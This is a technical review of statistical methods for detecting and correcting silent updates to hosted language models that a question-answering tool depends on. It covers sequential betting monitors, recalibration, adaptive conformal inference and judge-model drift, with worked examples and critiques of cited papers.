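That speed assumes that the company knows the old share exactly and can guess the new one well, and that the questions are independent and keep the same mix. If users ask easier questions at weekends, the method can raise an alarm even though the model hasn't changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) addresses the problem of guessing the change in advance with a method that learns what to bet on as the data arrive. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring in general as a trade-off between false alarms and detection delay.

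Li applied betting to a hosted judge that repeatedly scores a fixed set of items people have already labelled. The method bets that the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed. Because the items are fixed, a change in users' questions can't cause an alarm. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. It would suit a tool whose confidence comes from a hosted scorer, such as the medical-summary checker that relies on GPT-5-mini.

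### The cost of a late alarm

In the B3IT field study, a change counted only if the shift lasted at least four days, which excludes brief disturbances. A company that followed the same rule would learn of an update four days late. If its tool gets 10,000 questions a day and the update raises the risk by 0.049, as in the example of the more confident model, the delay leads to

$$10{,}000 \times 4 \times 0.049 = 1{,}960$$

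extra wrong answers. The tool would have given about as many in those four days without the update, so the total doubles.

| Delay before the alarm | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 300 questions | 15 |
| One day | 490 |
| Four days | 1,960 |

Reacting to a false alarm is also expensive, so a faster alarm isn't automatically better. If the company makes the tool abstain on every question until the new model has been checked, staff have to handle about 6,000 questions a day that the tool would otherwise answer. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap, sensitive tests like theirs to trigger a more thorough investigation. For a CRC user, that investigation has to include labelled answers from the new model, because the new risk can't be estimated from an alarm alone.

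## Measuring the new risk and recalibrating

After an alarm, the company can measure the tool's new error rate by marking some of the new model's answers as right or wrong. With enough marked answers, it can also compute a new threshold.

### How many answers to mark

Suppose the company leaves the threshold at 0.80, draws n new questions at random and marks what the tool does with them. Let R be the new risk and R̂ the average loss on the n questions. The threshold doesn't depend on these questions, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For any loss between 0 and 1,

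$$\Pr\left(R > \hat R + \varepsilon\right) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(20)/(2ε²), or about 1.5/ε². A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 600 labels, and a margin of 1 point requires about 15,000, because dividing the margin by 5 multiplies the number of labels by 25.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary as much as possible, as when half of all answers are wrong. It can be quite loose when the losses vary little, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Losses vary little when errors are rare, and the exact binomial bound then needs far fewer labels.

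| Margin above the measured rate | Hoeffding | Exact binomial, if 5% of the sample is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 600 | 120 |
| 1 point | 15,000 | 1,600 |

A large rise in risk is easier to detect than to rule out. If the update raised the risk to 9.8%, as in the example of the more confident model, a single binomial test on about 250 questions has a 90% chance of showing that the risk exceeds 5%. People would need to mark only about 190 answers, because the tool abstains on a quarter of the questions and an abstention has zero loss.

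### Watching the losses as labels arrive

A company that marks some answers every day will want to check the results every day, so it again needs a test that allows repeated checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a lower confidence bound on the new risk that holds at all times at once. Their monitor raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the old risk by more than a chosen tolerance. If a change never raises the risk by more than the tolerance, the probability of *ever* raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ. In one test on prediction sets for images, with a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused an alarm.

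The monitor can also use a fixed limit instead of the old risk. The 5% target used in conformal risk control (CRC) would be a bad limit, because a little under half of all calibration sets lead to a true error rate above 5%. With enough labels, the monitor would eventually detect even a rate of 5.2% and raise an alarm when the model had not been updated. A limit of 6.5% leaves room for most of these calibration sets.

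The monitor can also be slow to detect a late update because, to allow for gradual drift, it tests the average risk since monitoring began. If the company has marked 10,000 questions at a risk of 4.9% and an update raises the risk to 9.8%, that average takes about 4,800 more labels to pass 6.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any test does. This version bounds the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

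*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the expected detection delay of its method is shorter when the risk rises more. To estimate the delay for the CUSUM bet from the previous section, suppose the company marks 100 of its 10,000 questions a day, accepts an average of one false alarm a year, and bets optimally, which requires knowing both the old risk of 5% and the new risk.

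| New risk | Labels before the alarm | Days | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| 9.8% | 550 | 5.5 | 2,600 |
| 7.5% | 1,800 | 18 | 4,600 |
| 6% | 10,600 | 106 | 10,600 |

Small rises do more damage in total, because they go unnoticed for so much longer.

Marks from a judge model can shorten the delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to mark many answers and a few true labels to correct the judge's errors. Suppose the judge marks 12% of a large batch as wrong. On a small batch that people also marked, it marks 11% as wrong and they mark 8%. The judge overstates the error rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided both batches are random samples from the same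 period. A hosted judge can therefore change between periods without biasing the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on a small Qwen model, which received harder exam questions from step 200 onwards. Each step included one question with a true label and fifteen without. The average risk passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 with the judge's marks and at about step 530 without them. The alarm came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 was the judge and the monitor tuned how much it relied on the judge. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a lower chance would make these delays longer.

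### Betting against exchangeability

A developer can test exchangeability on labelled examples instead of estimating the risk. Vovk, Petej and colleagues do this in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) with a conformal test martingale, a running bet against exchangeability. Each example has a score for how badly its label fits the model's prediction. The p-value of a new example is the share of all examples so far, including itself, that score at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the examples are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

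A bet that multiplies the fortune by 1.5 − p is then fair, because this factor averages 1. If an update makes high scores more common, small p-values appear more often and the fortune can grow. As with the bets in the previous section, if there is no change, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%.

This test can raise an alarm over a harmless change. In an experiment with data on medical spending, *WATCH* shifted the population in a way that left coverage above its target, and the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. Its weighted form estimates how the inputs have changed, reweights the old scores to match, and bets only against what the weights don't explain. (A later correction to the theory added an assumption: given which examples came before, each new one must be independent of their order.)

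*WATCH* also runs a test on the inputs alone. If that test detects no change but the main one raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. For the question-answering tool, this pattern would suggest a new model rather than new questions, although a change in how people mark the answers would produce the same pattern.

Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that such tests depend heavily on the choice of score. In the example of the more confident model, let the score be the tool's confidence if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The update changes the scores of only some of the 15% of examples with wrong answers, so the average p-value falls from 0.500 to about 0.496. That drop is far too small for the bet above to profit from, even though the risk has doubled.

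### Monitoring without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model that predicts the first one's error from the input. They use old labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error above which the true error is usually large, and then monitor how many new inputs have predicted errors above it. The second model can be fairly crude. In tests on four tabular datasets, models that explained less than 30% of the variance in the errors still found 40% to 90% of the high-error cases.

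This method can miss a harmful silent update because its error predictor uses only the input. If the input is the question, the prediction is the same whichever model answers. An update could double the tool's error rate without changing the monitor's statistic, as long as users kept asking the same kinds of questions. The developer could also give the predictor the model's answer and confidence, but the predictor was trained on how these related to error in the old model, and the update may change that relationship. The control of false alarms also assumes that inputs with high predicted error but low actual error don't become more common. An update that improved the model on questions it often got wrong before would violate this assumption.

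The delays in the table come from different experiments, none of which involved a hosted model. The figures for Podkopaev and Ramdas and for both martingales come from *WATCH*, which compared them on three tabular datasets with a 1% limit on false alarms.

| Monitor | What it tests | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Whether the risk has risen beyond a tolerance | At most δ | 475–813 labels |
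| Zhang and colleagues | The same, with a judge's marks added | At most δ | About 220 labels, against 250 without the judge |
| Vovk and colleagues | Any break in exchangeability | At most δ | 115–192 labels |
| *WATCH* | Breaks that a change in the inputs doesn't explain | At most δ, if the weights are right | 116–190 labels |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Whether inputs with high predicted errors have become more common | At most δ, under the assumption above | A related label-free monitor never raised an alarm in an image test by Zhang and colleagues |

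The martingales were several times faster than the risk monitor, but they address an easier problem. They give the CRC user a good signal to mark more answers, while the risk monitor can show directly that the tool has exceeded its limit.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, run a separate bet for every candidate threshold and keep a list of those the data haven't ruled out. After an update, the data might rule out 0.80 as unsafe but leave 0.90 on the list. This doesn't certify that 0.90 is safe, because a threshold also stays on the list when there are too few labels to reject it. To choose a new threshold with a guarantee, the company has to recalibrate.

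### Rerunning the calibration questions

To recalibrate, the company sends the 999 stored questions to the current model, records the new answers and confidences, marks the answers, and applies the CRC rule. The more confident model gives 98 wrong answers at a threshold of 0.80 and 90 at 0.85, so the threshold has to rise further, until at most 49 remain. Shihab and colleagues call this calibration replay, and it recovered almost all the lost coverage in their fine-tuning experiments.

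The theorem applies again because the new model, g, produced all 999 loss curves and will also answer the next question. If the stored questions still resemble what users ask, the 1,000 curves are exchangeable. The size of the update doesn't matter, and the company doesn't need the old model's answers or an estimate of the distance between the models. But several things can invalidate the result.

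*The update may have learned the stored questions.* Shihab and colleagues keep their calibration examples out of all training for this reason. An API customer can't enforce that. The stored questions may come from a public benchmark, or the provider may train on customers' requests if its terms allow it. Suppose g has memorised the answers to 200 of the 999 questions and the rule selects a threshold that gives 49 wrong answers. All 49 are among the other 799 questions, so the true risk on new questions is 6.1%, not 5%. A hosted judge increases this danger if the company sends it the reference answers along with the questions. Replacing some stored questions with recent ones on every rerun limits the effect of memorisation and keeps the set up to date with what users ask.

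*The data may have influenced the decision to recalibrate.* If a separate stream of user questions triggered the alarm, the stored questions are unaffected. But if the company monitors the model by rerunning the stored questions, it recalibrates exactly when their outputs look unusual, so the stored questions are no longer a fair sample of g's behaviour. It can avoid this by using some stored questions only for monitoring and the rest only for calibration. The labels that triggered the alarm may also include some for answers from before the update, which provide no information about g.

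Repeating the calibration until the result looks good is worse. A team might dislike a strict new threshold, draw another 999 questions and recalibrate. If it calibrates five times in total and keeps the least cautious threshold, the expected risk is about 5.8%, even though each calibration was valid on its own.

*The model may change during the rerun or soon after.* A quick equality test before and after the rerun reduces the first risk. The second grows with the time marking takes, because the company calibrates on stored outputs and the provider may update the model again in the meantime. Chauvin and colleagues found about one suspected change per endpoint every 14 months. At that rate, if marking takes two weeks, there is about a 3% chance that the new threshold is already out of date when first used.

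Even a perfect recalibration doesn't extend the guarantee to answers the tool gave after the update under the old threshold. If the alarm takes 5.5 days and marking takes another 14, about 195,000 questions arrive before the threshold is replaced.

The company can shorten it by recalibrating in stages. With the first 100 marked questions, the CRC rule allows four wrong answers, and the resulting threshold already satisfies the theorem. This threshold is less dependable than one from 999 questions, because its true risk typically lies between about 2% and 10%. Until those 100 are marked, the safest option is for the tool to abstain on every question.

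### A calibration set that grows

The theorem keeps a threshold's expected loss at or below 5% if the company fixes the number of labels in advance. It doesn't cover a company that recomputes the threshold after every new label and stops when it likes the result. Over a long series of recomputed thresholds, some will almost certainly have a risk above the target.

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, give a version of CRC for this situation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the whole sequence of labels, the true risk stays at or below α for *every* threshold computed along the way. The rule takes the smallest λ at which the average calibration loss is at most α − γ_n. For losses between 0 and 1 and α up to one half, the margin is

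$$\gamma_n = 1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,h_n}{n}}, \qquad h_n = 2\ln\left(1+\log_2\frac{n}{m}\right)+\ln\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta}.$$

Here m is the smallest number of labels at which the margin is at most α. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, m is 111, and with fewer labels the tool has to abstain on every question.

| Questions marked | Wrong answers allowed, ordinary CRC | Wrong answers allowed, anytime-valid CRC |
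|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | None (always abstain) |
| 200 | 9 | 1 |
| 500 | 24 | 9 |
| 999 | 49 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 249 | 193 |

Part of this strictness is needed for a high-probability guarantee, since even for a single fixed set of 999 examples the exact binomial bound allowed only 40 wrong answers. The rest is needed so that the company can check the results at any time. A company that won't use a threshold before it has 999 labels can set m to 999 in advance, and the rule then allows 33 wrong answers at that point. Hultberg and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any fixed margin that shrinks at a faster rate than theirs will almost surely fail at some point.

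If all thresholds in the sequence are safe at once, the least cautious of them is safe too. The company can therefore lower the threshold whenever new labels permit and never has to raise it again while the model stays the same.

The method assumes independent examples from one distribution, and Hultberg and colleagues leave model updates for future work. After an update, the company has to discard the old sequence and start a new one with g's answers. Each new sequence has its own 10% chance of failure, so over five updates the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%. A smaller δ lowers this chance but makes the tool abstain more often.

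### Who marks the answers

A script can mark multiple-choice and numerical answers against the stored references almost for free, but free text may need a person.

The company can save some of this work without weakening the guarantee. The CRC rule depends only on the threshold above which at most 49 wrong answers remain, so people can mark the answers from most to least confident and stop at the fiftieth wrong one.

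Mouzouni reduces the effort per label by having people check the system's most common answer instead of writing a reference answer. Each check takes seconds, and Mouzouni considers 50 to 100 checks enough to measure a system's reliability. That is very few for setting a CRC threshold with a 5% target, because with 50 questions the rule allows only one wrong answer.

A judge model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but Mouzouni shows that its systematic errors don't shrink with more calls. If the judge overlooks 30% of wrong answers, a calibration set in which it marks 49 errors really contains about 70, and the true risk is 7%. The correction Zhang and colleagues use helps measure the risk at a fixed threshold. Suppose people and the judge both mark 200 answers, the judge marks another 2,000, and the two disagree on 1% of answers. The combined estimate is then about as precise as one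 from 640 human marks.

A hosted judge can also change without notice, so a rise in the measured error rate could come from the tool or from the judge. Li's test on fixed, human-labelled items can distinguish these causes. If the judge's scores on these items shift before the main alarm or within a set period after it, the method attributes the rise to the judge.

This works only with enough rescoring. With 200 fixed items and the judge rescoring one after every fifth new answer, Li's method detected the switch between Gemini versions in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 new answers. With 50 items and one rescored after every twentieth answer, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs. In simulations of a harsher change to the judge alone, the method with the smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the tool in 48 of 60 runs.

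To measure how much of the disagreement between judge versions is ordinary noise, Zhang and Yang had each version of three open models score the same research proposals twice. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two runs of the same version had a τ between 0.68 and 0.82, except for the older Mistral version, which reached only 0.34. Between successive versions, τ was 0.61 for Qwen, 0.51 for Gemma and 0.18 for Mistral, each lower than between two runs of either version. Of the two sources of disagreement, only the additional disagreement between versions threatens CRC.

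Converting the old scores to the new scale doesn't solve the problem. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. The newer Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction for strictness could fit both.

Zhang and Yang recommend auditing a new judge before switching to it, using about 200 calls on items of known quality. The audit checks first whether the new judge still distinguishes good items from bad, then whether it ranks them differently from the old judge by more than the usual noise, and finally whether it has only become stricter or more lenient. If the judge supplies the tool's confidence, the company can correct for a changed ranking or a change in strictness by rescoring the calibration set and applying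 the CRC rule again. If the judge marks the answers, a new threshold would bring the error rate to 5% only by the new judge's standard, and the company needs human marks to find out what that standard is.

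## Adjusting the threshold as labelled outcomes arrive

Recalibration produces another fixed threshold, which the next silent update can make outdated. A company that quickly learns whether each answer was right can instead adjust the threshold after every question, raising it after a wrong answer and lowering it slightly otherwise. It then doesn't need to detect updates. But the guarantee covers the average over a long run of questions, not the next answer.

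### The update rule

For the question-answering tool, let L_t be the loss on question t, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The rule is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma\,(L_t - \alpha),$$

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.0095 and every other question lowers it by 0.0005, so 19 questions without an error cancel one error.

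To see what this guarantees, add up the first T updates. The intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t - \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\gamma T}.$$

The threshold can't rise above 1.0095. No confidence exceeds 1, so once the threshold passes 1, the tool abstains on every question, makes no errors, and the threshold falls again. If the threshold starts at 0.80, the number of wrong answers is therefore at most 5% of the number of questions plus 21. The error rate is then at most 7.1% after 1,000 questions and 5.2% after 10,000.

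This argument uses no probability. It holds for any sequence of questions and models, even if the provider replaces the model every hour.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès introduced this idea for prediction sets in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference (ACI). Their method adjusts the target level and recomputes the threshold from stored examples at each step, as ordinary conformal prediction would for that level. The level starts at α₁ = α and follows

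$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where err_t is 1 if the set misses the right answer. The sign is the opposite of the one for λ because a lower level means more caution.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, prove the long-run bound for their own version of the method. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0, the set includes every answer and can't miss. Above 1, it is empty and always misses. Summing the updates then gives

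$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With a starting level of 0.05 and a step of 0.01, the bound is 0.096 after 1,000 outcomes and 0.0096 after 10,000. The first figure is almost twice the target, but it is that large mainly because the bound also covers error rates below the target. By the same proof, the error rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), which is 0.006 after 1,000 outcomes.

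Only the upper limit on errors carries over to the question-answering tool, because the tool can always abstain but can't deliberately give a wrong answer when the level gets too high.

Feldman and colleagues extended online updating to other losses in 2023. The summing argument works for any loss between 0 and B, as long as the most cautious setting keeps the loss at or below α. Unlike the proof for conformal risk control (CRC), it doesn't require the loss to fall as λ rises.

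### A different promise from CRC's

| | CRC | Online updating |
|---|---|---|
| What the bound covers | Expected loss on the next question | Average loss over all questions so far |
| What must hold | Exchangeable examples | Nothing about the questions or the model |
| Labels needed | A calibration set, before use | One soon after every answer |
| After a silent update | No guarantee | The same bound on the average |

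A tool can easily meet a bound on its average error rate without being useful. Suppose it ignores its confidence score, answers every question until it makes a mistake, and then abstains on the next 19. It makes at most one mistake in any 20 consecutive questions, so its long-run error rate is at most 5%. But a user who asks just after a run of abstentions gets an unfiltered answer. Online updating uses the confidence score more sensibly, but its guarantee doesn't rule out this behaviour.

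Adjusting the threshold this way also permits a burst of errors after an update. In the earlier example of the more confident model, the risk rises to 9.8% at a threshold of 0.80 and 9.0% at 0.85. Suppose a threshold of 0.95 brings it back to 5%. By the summing formula, the threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.95 after 0.15/0.01 = 15 more wrong answers than the target allows. This is as good as detecting the update within 300 questions, but it requires marking about 7,500 answers a day immediately. If the marks arrive a day late, the tool gives 490 extra wrong answers before the threshold first responds.

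A larger step shortens the burst of errors but makes the tool erratic. With γ = 0.1, two wrong answers in a row would move the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99, at which point the tool would answer almost no questions.

A good update can make the next bad one more harmful. Suppose the provider improves the model so much that only 3% of its answers are wrong even when the tool answers everything. The threshold falls to 0 and, if nothing stops it, keeps falling by 0.0002 per question. After a week and 70,000 questions, it is at −14. If another update then raises the error rate to 15%, the threshold takes 14,000 questions to return to 0. Meanwhile, the tool gives 2,100 wrong answers instead of the 700 that a 5% rate would allow, without violating the long-run bound.

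The remedy is to keep the threshold from falling below 0. This can only make the tool more cautious, so the upper bound still holds, and the excess in *any* stretch of questions is at most 101 wrong answers.

### Online updating when the prompts change

Opoku and Banahene tested whether similarity weights improve online updating. Their method gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, relies on recent prompts when the current one is unfamiliar, and adjusts the level as in ACI. It sets an upper limit on the risk of each response, such as its toxicity, and counts an error when the actual risk exceeds the limit. A label arrives after every response, and the target error rate is 10%.

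The table shows error rates in the first 150 steps after each shift and in the worst 120 consecutive steps. The simulated results are averages over five kinds of stream, with 30 random seeds each. The toxicity results use text that GPT-2 generated from 4,000 real prompts, arranged in blocks by prompt toxicity.

| Rule | Simulated, after shifts | Simulated, worst 120 steps | Toxicity, after shifts |
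|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% | 98.6% | 14.4% |
| Recent examples, fixed level | 31.1% | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| Recent examples, online updates | 9.5% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 18.6% | 9.5% |

The online update accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, recomputing the threshold from recent examples left the error rate after simulated shifts at three times the target. The similarity weights added little, and the long-run bound is the same for any weights. A later method by Gibbs and Candès that combines several step sizes did better on the simulated streams, with an error rate of 7.9% after shifts, partly because it was more conservative overall.

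Even with online updates, the error rate in the worst 120 steps was about twice the target. On the toxicity prompts, PromptShift-CRC's error rate was 12.1% in the first 25 steps after a shift and 9.0% in the next 125.

Meeting the target didn't always make the system useful. On MMLU exam questions, the small Qwen model was right 60.5% of the time, but the limit was almost always close to the maximum risk. A system that sent every question with a limit above 0.5 to a person would send at least 99.9% of them.

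In all the tests with real outputs, the model stayed fixed and only the prompts changed. After a silent update, the same prompts may instead go to a new model. Weights based only on the questions, including the similarity weights, wouldn't respond to that change, but the online update would because it depends on the errors.

### Missing labels

The simple rule for λ needs no labels for questions on which the tool abstains, because their loss is always 0. The long-run bound on the share of *all* questions that end in a wrong answer therefore still holds without those labels. The selective error rate, which is the share of answered questions that are wrong, can be higher. With a 5% bound and a tool that answers 60% of questions, it can reach about 8.3%.

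The company can bound the selective error rate by leaving the threshold unchanged after each abstention. The same sum then runs over answers only, so the number of wrong answers exceeds 5% of the *answers* by at most 21. But once the threshold rises above 1, the tool abstains on every question, so the threshold stays there until the company recalibrates the tool.

Answers without labels are a bigger problem. If the company marks a random 1% of answers, it can count each marked error as 100 errors, which gives the right total on average. But with γ = 0.01, a single marked error would raise the threshold by about 1 and shut the tool down. To keep the movement near 0.01 per marked error, the company has to reduce γ to 0.0001. Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 then takes about 1,500 extra wrong answers instead of 15. The bound also applies to the estimated error rate, which has sampling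 error.

Relying on complaints is worse because the missing labels aren't random. If users report half of all errors, the rule keeps reported errors near 5% of questions while the true error rate reaches 10%.

Kotte argues that missing labels make a stronger guarantee impossible. If labels arrive only for answered questions and anything may change, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee that the error rate among its answers always stays at or below the target. In the proof, an opponent makes the first answer wrong, so the error rate is 100%. Labels for earlier abstentions wouldn't prevent this, so the proof works equally well with full feedback. The result shows that a guarantee against arbitrary changes needs some allowance for early errors, like the 21 above, whether or not abstentions are labelled.

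### Certifying thresholds while the tool runs

*Conformal Selective Acting*, by Khosravi and Huo (2026), aims for a guarantee on the selective error rate that holds at every moment with high probability. The method keeps 15 candidate thresholds and runs a separate bet for each, starting a fortune that grows when an answer the candidate would allow is right and shrinks when it is wrong. If a candidate's true error rate is above the target, its fortune is unlikely ever to become large. The method certifies a candidate once its fortune reaches 300 (for δ = 10%), and the system uses the least cautious certified threshold.

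Certification can be slow for strict targets. With a 5% target, the fortune in the betting rule grows by about 0.28% per right answer, so even a candidate that makes no errors needs about 2,060 labelled answers to be certified.

Under the theorem, the error rate among answers stays within a margin of the target at all times with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, but its constants are unspecified. The guarantee holds even if the examples are not exchangeable and the model changes between questions, provided that every certified threshold remains safe, apart from a drift allowance that the operator has to set in advance.

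A harmful silent update breaks this condition. If the method has certified 0.80 on the old model and the new model gives far more wrong answers at that threshold, the basic version never withdraws the certificate. A second version discards all certificates on a fixed schedule, and each reset uses up roughly 100 to 400 questions. If the update comes just after a reset, the tool can still use an unsafe threshold until the next reset.

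The method also normally uses labels for abstained questions, to find out whether a less cautious threshold would be safe. Without them, it can keep its current threshold but can't certify a less cautious one. Khosravi and Huo prove that the guarantee still holds if the system checks only a random share of questions. In a test with a 40% target, checking 10% of questions instead of all of them delayed the first certificate from 70 questions to 705 and cut the share answered from 93% to 47%. The running error rate exceeded the limit in 6 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 under full checking.

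In their live tests, they changed the model by fine-tuning it with LoRA after each batch of questions. They generated 10,300 answers on five combinations of model and benchmark. In one run, the estimated safe threshold fell after three of the seven updates, although some of this is probably noise because each batch had only 100 questions.

The evaluation used shuffled replays of the stored answers. Shuffling mixes outputs from before and after each update, so the results don't show how the method responds when a model suddenly gets worse. The operator also made the updates itself and knew their dates.

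In 100 such replays, with targets between 15% and 40%, Conformal Selective Acting had no violations, not counting the first 500 answers of each replay. For one combination, error rates above the target were also allowed if they stayed within the theorem's margin, and the running error rate reached 57.7% in at least one replay despite a 40% target. The method answered at least 52% of questions on average in each combination. ACI violated the target in every replay for three of the four other combinations, but its final error rates averaged only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points above the target.

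Khosravi and Huo also ran 16 tests of distribution shift, in which they reordered the questions and kept the model fixed. Their method had no violations, but in nine of the tests it refused to answer any questions. This contradicts what they claim in the abstract, that it kept answering in every test.

### When no threshold can help

An update can also make the model so inaccurate that any safe tool has to abstain often. Let μ be the share of questions the model gets wrong when it answers them all, and p the share the tool answers. If the selective error rate is at most α, the answered questions contribute at most αp to μ, and the rest contribute at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to Kotte's floor on abstention:

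$$1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The tool's μ is 15%, so it must abstain on at least 10.5% of questions to reach a 5% selective error rate. If an update raised μ to 40%, the minimum would be 37%. Only a confidence score that ranks answers perfectly could achieve these minimums. CRC's own loss counts wrong answers among all questions, so the minimum abstention rate under it is slightly lower, at μ − α, or 10% and 35%.

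Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it unchanged on another, for example going from names in news articles to names in social media posts, while keeping the models the same. The error rate among answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, and in the other two the system answered almost nothing. The base error rate on the new dataset ranged from 40% to 84%, so to meet the target, any method would have had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of questions, depending on the case.

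Kotte reports the same count of 14 for ACI and concludes that adaptation can't overcome the floor. The floor does make heavy abstention unavoidable, but the ACI results are poor evidence about how a correct rule would behave. The paper's system answers when its score is at least λ, as the tool does, but the printed update is

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{t-1}+\gamma\,(\alpha-L_t).$$

This update lowers the threshold after a wrong answer, so the system then answers more often. The same sign appears in the main equation, the pseudocode and a theorem about "the implemented update".

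The results suggest that the experiments used this sign too. In eight of the 16 cases, ACI abstained on at most 10% of questions while 43% to 73% of its answers were wrong. A correct rule would have kept raising the threshold until abstention reached at least 30%. In two other cases, the system got stuck abstaining on every question, which is what the printed rule would cause, because each abstention raises the threshold further. Kotte also reports that ACI cut the share of violations from 60% to 4% when the data were in their original order, but unless the code differs from the paper, that result doesn't support online updating either.
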